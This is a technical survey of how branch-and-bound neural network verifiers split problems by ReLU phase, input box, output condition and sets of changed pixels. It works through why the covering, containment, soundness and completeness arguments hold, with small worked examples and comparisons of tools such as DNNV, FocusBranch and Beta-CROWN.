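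A small mistake in the tree can leave some inputs uncovered. Suppose a faulty program splits the example network into one leaf where h1 is active and one where h2 is inactive. Each leaf is a legitimate specification split, but the two edges refer to different neurons. If h1 is active, then x ≥ 0, and if h2 is inactive, then −x < 0, so x > 0. Neither leaf contains a negative input. The output is 1 throughout both leaves, so if the property is o ≤ 1.5, a perfect analyser verifies both and the program returns Verified, even though x = −1 gives an output of 2 and violates the property.

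Omitting even a single input from the split can make the verifier unsound. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x, so the property that its output is greater than 0 fails only at x = 0. If a program split the region into x > 0 and x < 0, the property would hold in both parts but not in the whole. This example needs a strict inequality in ψ. The network's output is continuous, so if it is at least c everywhere except at one point inside the region, it is at least c there too. But local robustness requires a strict inequality, since a tie between two labels counts as a violation.

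Containment fails when a part includes inputs from outside the region. The example network satisfies o ≤ 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. Suppose the program doesn't copy φ into the inactive leaf, so that this leaf contains every negative x. At x = −2, h1 = 0, h2 = 2 and h3 = 0, and the output is 4. The network does produce this output, so running it again won't expose the error. The program must also check that the input satisfies φ. The leaves still cover the region, so if the program returned Verified using a sound analyser, the answer would be correct.

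If the parts cover the region and lie inside it, the minimum output over the region equals the smallest of the minima over the parts. If the parts leave some of the region uncovered, the smallest of their minima can be too high, which can produce a false Verified. It can be too low if a part extends outside the region, and this can produce a false Counterexample.

Zhang and colleagues' proof that the answer "true" is correct requires a sound analyser and leaves that cover all cases of the split ReLUs. For the answer "false", they instead run the network on each suspected counterexample. In their pseudocode, this check takes the input, the network and ψ, but not φ, so it also relies on the analyser to propose only inputs from the original region. A counterexample doesn't have to belong to the leaf that produced it. Because of the relaxation, the analyser may propose an input at which a neuron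 it assumed to be active is inactive. If that input satisfies φ and its output violates ψ, it still refutes the original property.

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, combines all three conditions by requiring a split to partition the parent. The union of the parts must equal the parent, which gives both covering and containment, and no two parts may overlap. The proof that closing all the children closes the parent uses only the union condition, so it doesn't need disjointness. Disjointness also conflicts with the paper's own neuron splits, which assume a pre-activation of at least 0 in one part and at most 0 in the other. If any input makes the pre-activation exactly 0, the two parts overlap and the lemma, read literally, doesn't apply, although its conclusion is still true.

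### Why overlap at zero is harmless

The papers treat z = 0 differently. Ugare and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and De Palma and colleagues define the inactive case as z < 0, so each input belongs to exactly one side of a split. Yang and colleagues, Swisa and Katz, and Gokavarapu use z ≤ 0, so an input with z = 0 belongs to both sides.

A practical reason to use z ≤ 0 is that linear-programming solvers work with non-strict inequalities. Under a strict inequality, a minimum may not exist. In the inactive leaf of the example network, the output is 1 − x, which has a minimum of 1 at x = 0. If the leaf required x < 0, the output could get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

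Including z = 0 on both sides preserves covering, since the parts only get larger, and containment, since both parts still include φ. The analyser's description of the neuron also stays exact, because the analyser replaces the ReLU by h = z in the active part and by h = 0 in the inactive part, and these agree at z = 0. The only drawback is that the verifier examines any input with z = 0 twice.

If the overlap were wider, with z ≥ −0.1 in one part and z ≤ 0.1 in the other, Lemma 1's reasoning would still apply because every input would belong to at least one part. But the analyser could no longer replace the ReLU by a straight line in either part. At z = −0.1, for example, h = z would give −0.1, while the true neuron outputs 0. This error would come from the analyser's description of the network, not from the overlap itself.

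*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a machine-checked proof that splitting a query into the cases z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 covers every solution. The proof uses Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run the programs it reasons about. By its lemma, any solution of a query containing the constraint f = ReLU(z) is also a solution of one of two simpler queries, one that adds z ≥ 0 and f = z and another that adds z ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0.

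The lemma does not prove containment. The inactive query requires f ≤ 0 rather than f = 0, so unless another constraint requires f ≥ 0, it allows negative values that no ReLU can output. These extra values can make it harder to prove that the original query is unsatisfiable, but they cannot make such a proof wrong, because if a query that allows them has no solution, neither does the query without them.

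Covering has to be checked for every split in the tree. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) argues that a tree proves the original query unsatisfiable because each leaf contains a proof that its own subquery is unsatisfiable. That inference also requires the leaves to cover the region. With the faulty split on h1 and h2, every leaf can have a valid proof while half of the region has none. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) has a proof checker confirm that all the splits are correct and certify each leaf. The checker built by Desmartin and colleagues tests at every internal node whether the two children are the active and inactive cases of a single ReLU, so it would reject the faulty split.

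## Splitting output conditions, input regions and sets of pixels

Besides splitting on the phases of ReLUs, verifiers can separate the parts of an output condition, cut the input region into boxes, or, when an attacker may change only a few pixels, group the images by which pixels change. The covering argument from the previous section also applies to splits of the input region and of sets of pixels, but the reason the parts cover the whole is different. Splits of the output condition need a separate argument, and one split of this kind looks valid but is wrong.

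### "And" splits but "or" does not

Suppose ψ has the form "A and B". Every input in the region satisfies both conditions exactly when every input satisfies A and every input satisfies B, so

(φ, A and B)  ⟺  (φ, A) and (φ, B).

A local robustness property for a network with ten labels splits into nine properties, each requiring the correct label to score higher than one of the other labels. A counterexample to any of the nine is a counterexample to the original.

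Now suppose ψ is "A or B". If every input satisfies A, or if every input satisfies B, the property holds. The converse is false, because some inputs may satisfy only A and others only B. The three-neuron network from the first section has outputs from 1 to 2 when −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The condition "o ≤ 1.5 or o ≥ 1.5" is true of every number, so the property holds. But x = −1 gives 2, which violates "o ≤ 1.5", and x = 0.5 gives 1, which violates "o ≥ 1.5". A program that checked the two halves separately and returned Counterexample when both failed would be unsound, because each of these inputs satisfies the other half.

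A verifier can still prove one half of the "or" at a time if it splits the inputs first. For x ≤ −0.5 the output is 1 − x, which is at least 1.5, and for x ≥ −0.5 the output is at most 1.5. The verifier then has to prove only one half in each region, and it can prove different halves in different regions.

A verifier can search separately for violations of A and of B if the output condition ψ is "A and B", because an input that violates either one violates ψ. This doesn't work if ψ is "A or B", because an input must then violate both, and the two searches might return different inputs that each violate only one.

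### Reducing any property to robustness problems

Many verifiers accept only one kind of property. MIPVerify, for example, accepts only local robustness properties. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) describes a program that rewrites other properties into a form such verifiers accept. In its example, a network that classifies images of clothing should score "pullover" at least as high as "sneaker" whenever "coat" gets the highest score. This is an "or" condition on the output, which holds if another label scores higher than "coat" or if "pullover" scores at least as high as "sneaker".

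The reduction has five steps:

1. Negate the property, so that it describes a violation.
2. Rewrite the negation in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands" of linear inequalities. Each "and" is a disjunct and describes one way to violate the property.
3. In each disjunct, separate the inequalities on the inputs from those on the outputs. Write each output inequality as a·y ≤ b, where y is the list of outputs, a is a list of coefficients and b is a constant.
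4. Build a suffix network that takes y as its input. It has one hidden neuron, ReLU(a·y − b), for each inequality. Its first output, s₀, is the sum of these neurons, and its second output, s₁, is always 0.
5. Attach the suffix to the original network, and ask a verifier to prove s₀ > s₁ for every input that satisfies the disjunct's input constraints.

Each hidden neuron is 0 if its inequality holds and positive if it fails. The sum s₀ is therefore 0 exactly when y satisfies the whole disjunct, so s₀ ≤ s₁ exactly when the input is a violation of that kind. If we treat s₀ and s₁ as the scores of two labels, step 5 amounts to checking whether the extended network always chooses the first label, which is a robustness problem.

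For the clothing property, the negation is "coat scores at least as high as every other label, and pullover scores lower than sneaker". These conditions are all joined by "and", so the reduction produces one problem. With ten labels, the suffix has ten hidden neurons. The reduction never checks the halves of the original "or" separately, so it avoids the mistake described above.

Theorem 1 of Shriver and colleagues states that the original property holds if and only if all the new problems hold. If an input violates the original, it satisfies at least one disjunct and so refutes that disjunct's problem. Conversely, an input that refutes one of the new problems satisfies a disjunct of the negation, so it violates the original. The equivalence is joint, since a proof of one problem rules out only one kind of violation. (In the proof, the new problems cover all inputs between 0 and 1, whereas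 the algorithm keeps each disjunct's own input constraints. The theorem needs the algorithm's version, because an input outside φ could otherwise refute a new problem without violating the original property.)

For the three-neuron network, the negation of the property 0.8 ≤ o ≤ 2.1 has two disjuncts, o < 0.8 and o > 2.1. Apart from a tiny adjustment for the strict inequalities, the suffix for the first disjunct computes s₀ = ReLU(o − 0.8) and the suffix for the second computes s₀ = ReLU(2.1 − o). Since o lies between 1 and 2, the first suffix outputs at least 0.2 and the second at least 0.1, so both problems hold and therefore the property does too.

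The adjustment matters more for "o ≤ 1.5 or o ≥ 1.5". The negation is "o > 1.5 and o < 1.5", which no number satisfies. If the reduction made the inequalities non-strict but kept the bound at 1.5, the suffix would compute ReLU(1.5 − o) + ReLU(o − 1.5). This is 0 at o = 1.5, so the verifier would report x = −0.5 as a counterexample to a property that always holds. Shriver and colleagues instead replace "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent, which keeps the sum slightly above 0.

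They acknowledge that the real numbers have no such b′, because another number always lies between b′ and b. Their proof therefore relies on computer arithmetic, where no number lies between b′ and b. If a verifier analyzes the network in exact arithmetic, the smallest output could fall in this gap. The property o ≥ b would then be false, but the reduced problem would hold and the verifier would wrongly return Verified. The gap is only about 10⁻¹⁶ wide for 64-bit numbers near 1, but the equivalence is no longer exact. Keeping b instead of b′ would prevent this error, but outputs equal to b would then count as violations.

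Disjunctive normal form can also be long. If a violation requires 20 conditions, each an "or" of two inequalities, writing out every combination gives 2²⁰ disjuncts, about a million. One alternative is to keep them together. According to Ladner and colleagues, Agate, a tool that Shriver entered in the 2026 verification competition, uses a similar transformation but combines all the subproblems into a single model.

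Shriver and colleagues tested whether 13 existing verifiers could handle 19 benchmarks, with and without their program DNNV. Of the 223 verifier-benchmark pairs that could possibly work, the verifiers supported 68 on their own and 166 with DNNV. Part of this gain comes from simplifying networks and converting file formats. DNNV also runs the original network on every reported counterexample to check that the input and output violate the original property, so an error in the reduction should not produce a false counterexample.

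### The same structure in VNN-LIB files

VNN-LIB files describe violations, so whoever writes one has already carried out the first step of the reduction. The language has "and" and "or" but no "not". For the property 0.8 ≤ o ≤ 2.1, with input X and output Y, the assertions are:

```
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.8) (> Y[0] 2.1)))
```

Each operator comes before its arguments, and listing several assertions has the same effect as joining them with "and". Someone who forgot to negate the property and asserted that Y is at least 0.8 would be asking for an input on which the network behaves well.

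Ladner and colleagues explain that competition files use an "or" of "ands" for both inputs and outputs. For robustness, the output condition is met when the network predicts any of the other labels. In the input part, an "or" can describe several separate boxes. In both cases a tool may examine the alternatives one at a time.

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a new version of the language in December 2025. Version 1.0 had no precise grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of it, and it assumed one network with one input list and one output list. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and lets authors state which type of number each variable uses. Roy and colleagues describe three further additions:

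- A network can have several inputs and outputs, such as an image together with a list of measurements.
- A query can constrain values inside the network. If the model file exposes a neuron's pre-activation z, an author can assert z ≥ 0, so it becomes possible to write a leaf of a ReLU specification tree as an ordinary query.
- A query can involve several networks. Two copies of one network can express monotonicity, the claim that raising an input never lowers the output. Two networks with the same structure but different weights can express that retraining changed the outputs very little.

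Before version 2.0, people verified several networks together by merging them into one model. This prevented tools from sharing bounds between copies, and the merged model was not the one in use. In the 2026 competition, every main-track benchmark came with a version 2.0 file, and four extended-track benchmarks came only in that version. Most tools could read most of the new files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained something they did not support.

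### Cutting the input region

When φ describes a box, each input xᵢ has a lowest and a highest allowed value. Ugare and colleagues describe the usual split, which cuts one input's range in half and leaves the others unchanged. If m is the midpoint, one child adds the condition xᵢ ≤ m and the other adds xᵢ ≥ m. Every number is at most m or at least m, so the children together cover the parent. Each child only adds a condition, so neither extends outside the parent. The children share the inputs with xᵢ = m, but this overlap is as harmless as the one at z = 0. The same reasoning applies to a cut at any other point in the range.

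Splitting an input box works with any activation function because the split constrains only the inputs. Each child is another box, so an analyser that can handle the parent can handle the children. A smaller box also narrows the range of each pre-activation, which tightens the relaxations.

Splitting a neuron's range depends much more on the activation function. Splits that work for the ReLU also work for the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of 0 on the negative side, because both consist of two straight pieces. The sigmoid and tanh are smooth curves, and every part of them is still curved, so some error remains after any finite number of splits. Ugare and colleagues conclude that splitting these neurons can tighten the bounds but cannot give complete verification.

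The drawback of bisection is that it usually shrinks the relaxation error without removing it. Suppose the three-neuron network has the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, so that the midpoint, −0.25, is not where any neuron changes phase. The triangle relaxation gives these bounds:

| Interval for x | Relaxed lower bound on o | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 (the parent) | 0.667 | 1 |
| −1 to −0.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
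| −0.25 to 0.5 | 0.833 | 1 |

One cut is enough to prove o ≥ 0.8. Proving o ≥ 0.9 takes a second cut, at x = 0.125, which raises the smallest bound to 0.917. Splitting on h1 instead gives the exact minimum of 1 immediately. Bisection cannot prove o ≥ 1 here, because no midpoint falls on 0.

The more serious problem is the number of inputs. Halving every side of a box with d inputs produces 2ᵈ smaller boxes. That is 32 boxes for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, and about 10²³⁶ for a 28 × 28 image, which has 784. Halving only one input's range doesn't help much. If all 784 pixels contribute equally to a neuron's pre-activation, halving one pixel's range narrows the pre-activation's range by only 0.06%.

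ReLU splitting can also produce exponentially many leaves, but each split fixes the phase of a neuron that may depend on all the pixels, so it can remove far more error than splitting the range of one pixel. The number of inputs is therefore a better guide than network size to whether input bisection is practical. One family of competition networks has up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, whereas an image classifier in the same competition has about 150,000 inputs.

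Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on smaller networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once. The covering argument also applies to this combined split.

### Splitting by which pixels change

When an attack can change up to ε pixels by any amount, the input region contains every image that differs from the original in at most ε pixels. Neither boxes nor ReLU phases match this structure. Any one pixel can take any value, so the smallest box containing the region contains every possible image and no longer limits how many pixels change. A verifier could instead examine each set of pixels separately, but a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

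*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the region into groups of these sets. Each problem in its search, called a node, has a level l and a focus set S of at least l pixels. The node covers the images in the region with at most ε − l changed pixels outside S. If such an image has exactly ε changed pixels, at least l of them must therefore be inside S.

Their example has eight pixels, ε = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2. An image with pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 changed belongs to this node, because only 5 and 6 are outside S. Changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 gives an image that doesn't belong, because 2, 4 and 5 are all outside S. At level 0 the node covers the whole region, because the changed pixels can be anywhere. The same is true at any level if S contains every pixel.

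FocusBranch first tries to verify a node by computing a lower bound on the margin between the correct label and the other labels, without listing the sets of pixels. Once bound propagation has reduced the margin to a weighted sum of the pixels, the worst case comes from choosing the l most damaging pixels in S and then the ε − l most damaging of all the remaining pixels. If the bound is not positive, FocusBranch splits the node by one of two rules.

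**When S has more than l pixels**, the rule replaces S by several smaller focus sets and keeps the level the same. The smaller sets form a covering design, a collection of sets of equal size chosen so that every group of l pixels from S is inside at least one of them. For S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} are enough. S contains six pairs, and each appears in at least one set:

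| Pair | Sets that contain it |
|---|---|
| 1, 3 | {1, 3, 7} and {1, 3, 8} |
| 1, 7 | {1, 3, 7} |
| 1, 8 | {1, 3, 8} |
| 3, 7 | {1, 3, 7} and {3, 7, 8} |
| 3, 8 | {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} |
| 7, 8 | {3, 7, 8} |

The children cover the parent because every image in the parent belongs to at least one child. If an image changes at least l pixels in S, some child's focus set contains l of those changed pixels, which leaves at most ε − l changes outside the focus set. If the image changes fewer than l pixels in S, these can be combined with unchanged pixels from S to make a group of l, and some child's focus set contains that group. Any changes outside this focus set are then also outside S, and there are at most ε − l of those.

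When S has exactly l pixels and l is less than ε, the rule creates one child for each pixel outside S, adding that pixel to S and raising l by one. With eight pixels, the node with S = {1, 3} and l = 2 has six children. If an image in the parent changes some pixel outside S, the child that adds this pixel contains the image, because one fewer changed pixel is now outside S. If the image changes nothing outside S, every child contains it.

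Every image in a child is also in the parent. Under the first rule, a smaller focus set can only increase the number of changes outside it, so the limit becomes stricter. Under the second, removing the added pixel from the focus set puts at most one more change outside it, which the parent's limit allows. Deng and colleagues therefore prove that the children together contain exactly the parent's images.

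The children overlap: the image that changes pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, for example, belongs to two of the three children in the covering design. The overlap duplicates some work but also saves some. The node with focus set {1, 3, 5} and level 3 is a child of three nodes, with focus sets {1, 3}, {1, 5} and {3, 5}. A proof for any of these parents also covers the child, so FocusBranch can drop it. Deng and colleagues point out that disjoint children would rule out this shortcut, because only one parent's proof would then cover each child.

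When S has exactly ε pixels and the level is also ε, neither rule applies, so FocusBranch passes the node to a mixed-integer linear programming solver. FocusBranch's guarantees then depend on that solver.

### How well pixel splitting works

Deng and colleagues compared FocusBranch with two earlier tools that also use covering designs, CoVerD and its successor CoVerD+top-t-GP. The earlier tools allow changes only inside the set they are examining, so that set must contain all ε changed pixels. FocusBranch can start at a lower level, which it picks for each image by testing a sample of nodes. The comparison at ε = 5 used 11 networks and a limit of 30 minutes per image, and excluded images for which the researchers already knew a successful attack.

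| Networks | Images | FocusBranch | CoVerD+top-t-GP | CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 (87.2%) | 179 (42.5%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 (85.9%) | 196 (61.4%) | 99 (31.0%) |

Some of this improvement comes from FocusBranch processing many nodes in parallel on graphics processors, which CoVerD+top-t-GP cannot do. On one fully connected network with 70 images, FocusBranch verified 61 and CoVerD+top-t-GP verified 31. When Deng and colleagues made FocusBranch always start at level ε, as the older tool does, it still verified 56. Most of the gain on that network therefore came from the implementation, and choosing the level added five images. Using only the second splitting rule reduced the total to 49, so the two rules work better together than either alone. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch chose a lower starting level less often, and Deng and colleagues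 attribute its advantage there to parallel processing.

The number of pixel sets still limits the method. Allowing six changed pixels instead of five multiplies the number of sets by about 130, and FocusBranch verified only 57% of images across the same 11 networks, down from 87%.

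## The soundness and completeness theorems and what they assume

Even with Lemma 1, a verifier can fail to prove a true property or never stop, so it needs separate theorems about what it returns. Ugare and colleagues prove one for soundness and one for completeness. The soundness theorem follows from their definitions. The completeness proof also requires the analyser to always reach an answer once the verifier has split every ReLU, a condition missing from their formal definition of an analyser. Fast bound-propagation analysers often don't meet this condition.

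### The soundness theorem

The theorems concern the branch-and-bound loop from the first section, which keeps a list of active leaves and returns Verified when the list is empty. (Ugare and colleagues wrote their version for a network that someone has updated, so their list starts with the leaves of an older tree. An ordinary search starts with the root alone.)

By their Theorem 2, if the algorithm returns Verified, the property holds. The proof has three premises:

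1. The leaves cover the input region. The starting tree is a specification tree, and every split produces a larger specification tree, so Lemma 1 applies to the final one.
2. The analyser is sound. If it returns Verified for a leaf, every input in that leaf gives an output that satisfies ψ.
3. The loop drops a leaf only when the analyser has verified it. An Unknown leaf also comes off the list, but both of its children replace it.

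The third premise ensures that every leaf of the current tree is either active or verified. When no active leaves remain, the analyser has verified every leaf, so the property holds at each one by the second premise. Lemma 1 then implies that the original property holds.

A poor choice of splits or a loose relaxation can therefore waste time, but it cannot cause a false Verified.

Theorem 2 doesn't cover the answer Counterexample. The argument for that answer is in the completeness proof and uses the other direction of Lemma 1. When a sound analyser returns Counterexample, a violating input exists by definition, but the analyser may not have found one, so a verifier that reports a specific input still has to check it.

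The same reasoning applies beyond ReLU classifiers. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a verifier for systems in which a neural network controls a vehicle or other machine over many time steps. CLIPPER can split a neuron or the range of a state variable, such as the machine's speed at step 15. Its soundness proof uses induction over the tree of subproblems and assumes only that the bounds are sound and that every trajectory of a parent belongs to at least one child. The children sometimes overlap because CLIPPER enlarges their regions to fit a grid, but this doesn't affect soundness.

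### Why the search ends

Lemma 2 of Ugare and colleagues states that the algorithm always terminates. The algorithm splits each ReLU at most once on any path down the tree. With n ReLUs, no path has more than n splits, so the tree has at most 2ⁿ leaves and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 nodes, and the search ends whatever order it follows. In their worked example, the network has four ReLUs, which allows up to 31 analyser calls, and the verifier needed nine.

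The proof assumes that every analyser call ends and that the algorithm never splits the same ReLU twice on one path. The definition of a branching heuristic allows only unsplit ReLUs, but the pseudocode picks the highest-scoring ReLU from the whole network. A program that followed the pseudocode literally could split h1 in a leaf where h1 is already inactive. One child would be empty and the other would be the same problem as the leaf, so the program could repeat this split forever.

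The lemma also applies only to splits on neurons. A program can halve an input range indefinitely, so the number of ReLUs doesn't limit the depth of a tree of input splits.

### The gap in the completeness proof

By Theorem 3, if the property holds, the algorithm terminates and returns Verified. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the algorithm doesn't return Verified. It always terminates, so it must return Counterexample. The property then fails at some leaf, and by Lemma 1 the original property fails as well, which contradicts the assumption.

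The weak step is the inference from "terminates" to "returns Verified or Counterexample". If the analyser returns Unknown at a leaf where the verifier has already split every ReLU, the pseudocode calls for another split, but no ReLU is left. The depth limit ensures that the search reaches this point after finitely many steps, but it doesn't determine what to return there. A working program would have to return Unknown.

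The definition of a sound analyser allows this, because it permits Unknown for any problem. With an analyser that always returns Unknown, the algorithm would split every ReLU on every path and never return Verified, even for a true property. Theorem 3 therefore doesn't follow from the definitions as written.

Ugare and colleagues mention the missing premise only informally. Their overview says that the analyser is exact when the verifier has split all the ReLUs. Later they describe the analysers in complete verifiers as exact for linear functions, and give DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, as an example. This second statement is too weak. Once every phase is fixed, the output is an affine function of the input, but the leaf contains only the inputs that satisfy the split conditions. An analyser that is exact for the affine function can still give a loose bound if it minimises that function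 over a region larger than the leaf.

The completeness proof needs an analyser that is exact at the leaves, meaning that it never returns Unknown once no further split is possible. A leaf reaches this point when each of its ReLUs is either split or stable, since stable neurons don't need splitting. With such an analyser, the proof works for both true and false properties. The search ends after finitely many steps and no leaf can stay Unknown, so the algorithm returns Verified or Counterexample, and soundness ensures that this answer is correct.

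The gap is in the written proof and may not affect the tool. For ReLU splitting, the tool uses a linear-programming analyser, which is exact at the leaves if the linear program includes the split conditions.

### A leaf with nothing left to split

The three-neuron network from the first section shows what happens without exactness. Its output is o = 2·h2 − h1 + h3, where h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and h3 = ReLU(x + 1). The property is o ≥ 0.8 on the region −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Suppose the verifier splits h2 first and then h1. No further split is possible, because h3 is always active on this region.

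In the leaf where h1 is inactive and h2 is active, both conditions are equivalent to x ≤ 0, and the output is 1 − x, whose minimum is 1.

Now consider an analyser that uses the phases to replace each ReLU with a straight line, but omits the condition x ≤ 0 when it minimises. Over the whole interval, 1 − x is lowest at x = 1, where it equals 0. This is below 0.8, so the analyser cannot verify the leaf. The real network outputs 1 at x = 1, so that point is not a counterexample either, and the analyser has to return Unknown.

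It does no better in two of the other three leaves:

| h1 | h2 | Inputs in the leaf | Output | Minimum over −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | Minimum over the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 1 − x | 0 | 1 |
| active | active | x = 0 | 1 − 2x | −1 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0 | 1 + x | 0 | 1 |

(The table includes x = 0 on both sides of each split.)

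The verifier would have succeeded if it had split h1 first and used a good slope for the lower line of h2's relaxation. With h1 active, the output is 2·h2 + 1, which is at least 1. With h1 inactive, it is 2·h2 + x + 1, and the line h2 ≥ −x/2 again gives a bound of 1. Splitting h2 first gives bounds of −1 and 0, both worse than the analyser's bound of 0.5 before any split. The order of splits can therefore change the verifier's answer if the analyser isn't exact at the leaves, even though, by Lemma 1, it cannot change whether the leaves are all true. A completeness theorem has to hold for every order the heuristic might choose.

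A linear program fixes this by keeping the condition. Minimising 1 − x subject to −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 0 gives 1, which verifies the leaf. The same approach works in any ReLU network because, at a fully split leaf, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input. Each split condition is therefore a linear inequality, and a linear program gives the leaf's exact minimum. The solver also returns an input where the minimum occurs, which the verifier can report if the property is false.

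### Leaves that contain no inputs

If inactive means z < 0, the leaf with both neurons inactive is empty, so the property holds there automatically. (If inactive means z ≤ 0, the leaf contains only x = 0.) But the analyser that omits the split conditions minimises x + 1 over the whole interval, gets 0 at x = −1 and returns Unknown. The verifier then fails to prove a true property because of a combination of phases that never occurs.

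*Fast and Complete* uses leaves like this to prove that branch and bound on ReLUs is incomplete if the analyser uses only bound propagation, such as DeepPoly. In its counterexample, two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, so the property that it is at least 0 holds. After both neurons are split, the two leaves where the phases agree have a lower bound of 0. The two leaves where the phases differ are impossible, but bound propagation computes x or −x over the whole interval and gets a lower bound of −1.

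According to Theorem 3.2 of the same paper, the method becomes complete if linear programming detects every infeasible leaf, meaning every leaf whose conditions no input satisfies. The proof discards those leaves and then argues that the network is linear in each remaining leaf, so bound propagation gives the exact minimum. The last step is wrong because bound propagation gives the exact minimum over the original region rather than over the leaf. In the example above, the leaf with h1 inactive and h2 active contains x = −0.5, so a feasibility check would not remove it. Its bound would stay at 0, below the threshold of 0.8, with nothing left to split. Besides detecting infeasible leaves, the analyser therefore has to use the split conditions when it bounds the feasible ones.

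The algorithm in *Fast and Complete* goes beyond what the theorem requires by using linear programming to compute bounds as well as to detect infeasible subproblems. This gives the exact minimum at a fully split leaf. Linear programming is slow, so the paper proposes to call it only when new splits no longer improve the bounds from bound propagation or when the verifier has split every unstable neuron. When the linear program settles a subproblem, the algorithm tries the parent next. If the parent is settled too, the algorithm can discard everything below it.

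The pseudocode uses a simpler trigger, calling the linear program once the number of open subproblems reaches a limit, which was 12,000 in the experiments. This trigger alone would not make a verifier complete. The three-neuron example never has more than three open subproblems, so a verifier that relied only on the limit would run out of splits without ever calling the linear program.

### Adding the split condition to the bound

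A way to use split conditions without a linear-programming solver comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*. Take the leaf where the output is 1 − x and the split condition is x ≤ 0, and choose any number β ≥ 0. Within the leaf, βx is never positive, so adding it can only lower the expression:

1 − x ≥ 1 − x + βx = 1 + (β − 1)x.

The right-hand side never exceeds the true output in the leaf, so its minimum over the whole interval from −1 to 1 is a valid lower bound for the leaf. That minimum is 1 − |β − 1|.

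| β | Lower bound for the leaf |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 |

With β = 0 this is the bound that omits the condition, and with β = 1 it is the exact minimum, which the linear program also finds. Any β from 0.8 to 1.2 proves o ≥ 0.8. The new term works because it raises the expression for positive x, which is outside the leaf and is where the misleading minimum was.

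The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a constraint with an extra term in the expression to be minimised. In a larger network, each split neuron has its own multiplier. Bound propagation works backwards from the output, and when it reaches a split neuron with pre-activation z, it adds βz if the neuron is inactive and −βz if it is active. Neither term is positive within the leaf. The analyser then writes z in terms of the previous layer and continues until only the inputs remain. Finally, it uses a simple formula to minimise an affine function over a box. The calculation therefore takes only slightly more computation than ordinary bound propagation and runs well on graphics processors.

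Wang and colleagues prove three results about this method:

- Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a sound bound. The search for better multipliers can stop at any time without risking a false Verified.
- If the analyser keeps the ranges of the pre-activations fixed and finds the best slopes and multipliers, its bound equals the minimum of the linear program with the split conditions.
- Branch and bound with this analyser is sound and complete.

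The completeness proof concerns the leaves where the verifier has split every unstable neuron. No relaxation remains there, so the analyser only has to choose the multipliers. The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so it has no local maximum below the global one. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the multipliers to raise the bound, therefore converges to the linear program's minimum over the leaf. This supplies the step missing from Theorem 3.2 of *Fast and Complete*.

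However, the bound can converge without reaching its limit in finitely many steps. If the property holds at a leaf with some margin, the bound eventually passes the threshold, as it does here once β is between 0.8 and 1.2. But proving o ≥ 1 requires β to be exactly 1, and gradient ascent might approach 1 without reaching it. The pseudocode also stops when the upper and lower bounds on the minimum differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, or when there are too many open subproblems. Either can happen before the verifier has an answer, so the completeness theorem describes the method without these two stopping conditions.

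When a property is false, a lower bound alone also doesn't identify a violating input. Suppose the property is o ≥ 1.1. In the same leaf, the best bound is 1, with β = 1. The expression 1 + (β − 1)x is then constant, so every x from −1 to 1 minimises it. The algorithm runs the network on one of these inputs. If it picks x = −1, the output is 2, which satisfies the property, and the algorithm misses the violation at x = 0. Ties like this one can make the upper and lower bounds differ even when all neurons are split, although Wang and colleagues state in a footnote that the bounds coincide in that case. To return a counterexample every time, the verifier must find an input that meets the split conditions and attains the minimum, which it could do by solving one linear program at the leaf.

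### Multipliers at infeasible leaves

Multipliers also deal with infeasible leaves. To see this clearly, change h2 in the example to ReLU(0.2 − x). If both neurons are inactive, then x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.2, which is impossible even with non-strict inequalities. The output formula for this leaf is still x + 1. With multipliers β₁ for h1 and β₂ for h2, the analyser minimises

1 + x + β₁x + β₂(0.2 − x)

over the interval from −1 to 1. If β₂ = β₁ + 1, the x terms cancel and the bound is 1 + 0.2β₂. That is 1.2 when β₂ = 1 and 21 when β₂ = 100, and it has no upper limit. In the terms of linear programming, an infeasible problem here has an unbounded dual. The verifier doesn't need a separate test for infeasibility, because the bound eventually passes any threshold and the leaf closes like any other.

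With ordinary bound propagation, the bound for this leaf would stay at 0. Splitting more neurons elsewhere in a larger network might not help, since every descendant of an infeasible leaf is also infeasible. Wang and colleagues note that the verifier also wastes work before the search reaches full depth, because it keeps splitting empty subproblems.

Their experiments suggest that the effect is large in practice. They used three image classifiers with 100 properties each and a time limit of one hour. The table compares their method with the one from *Fast and Complete*, which uses the same rule for choosing splits but has no multipliers.

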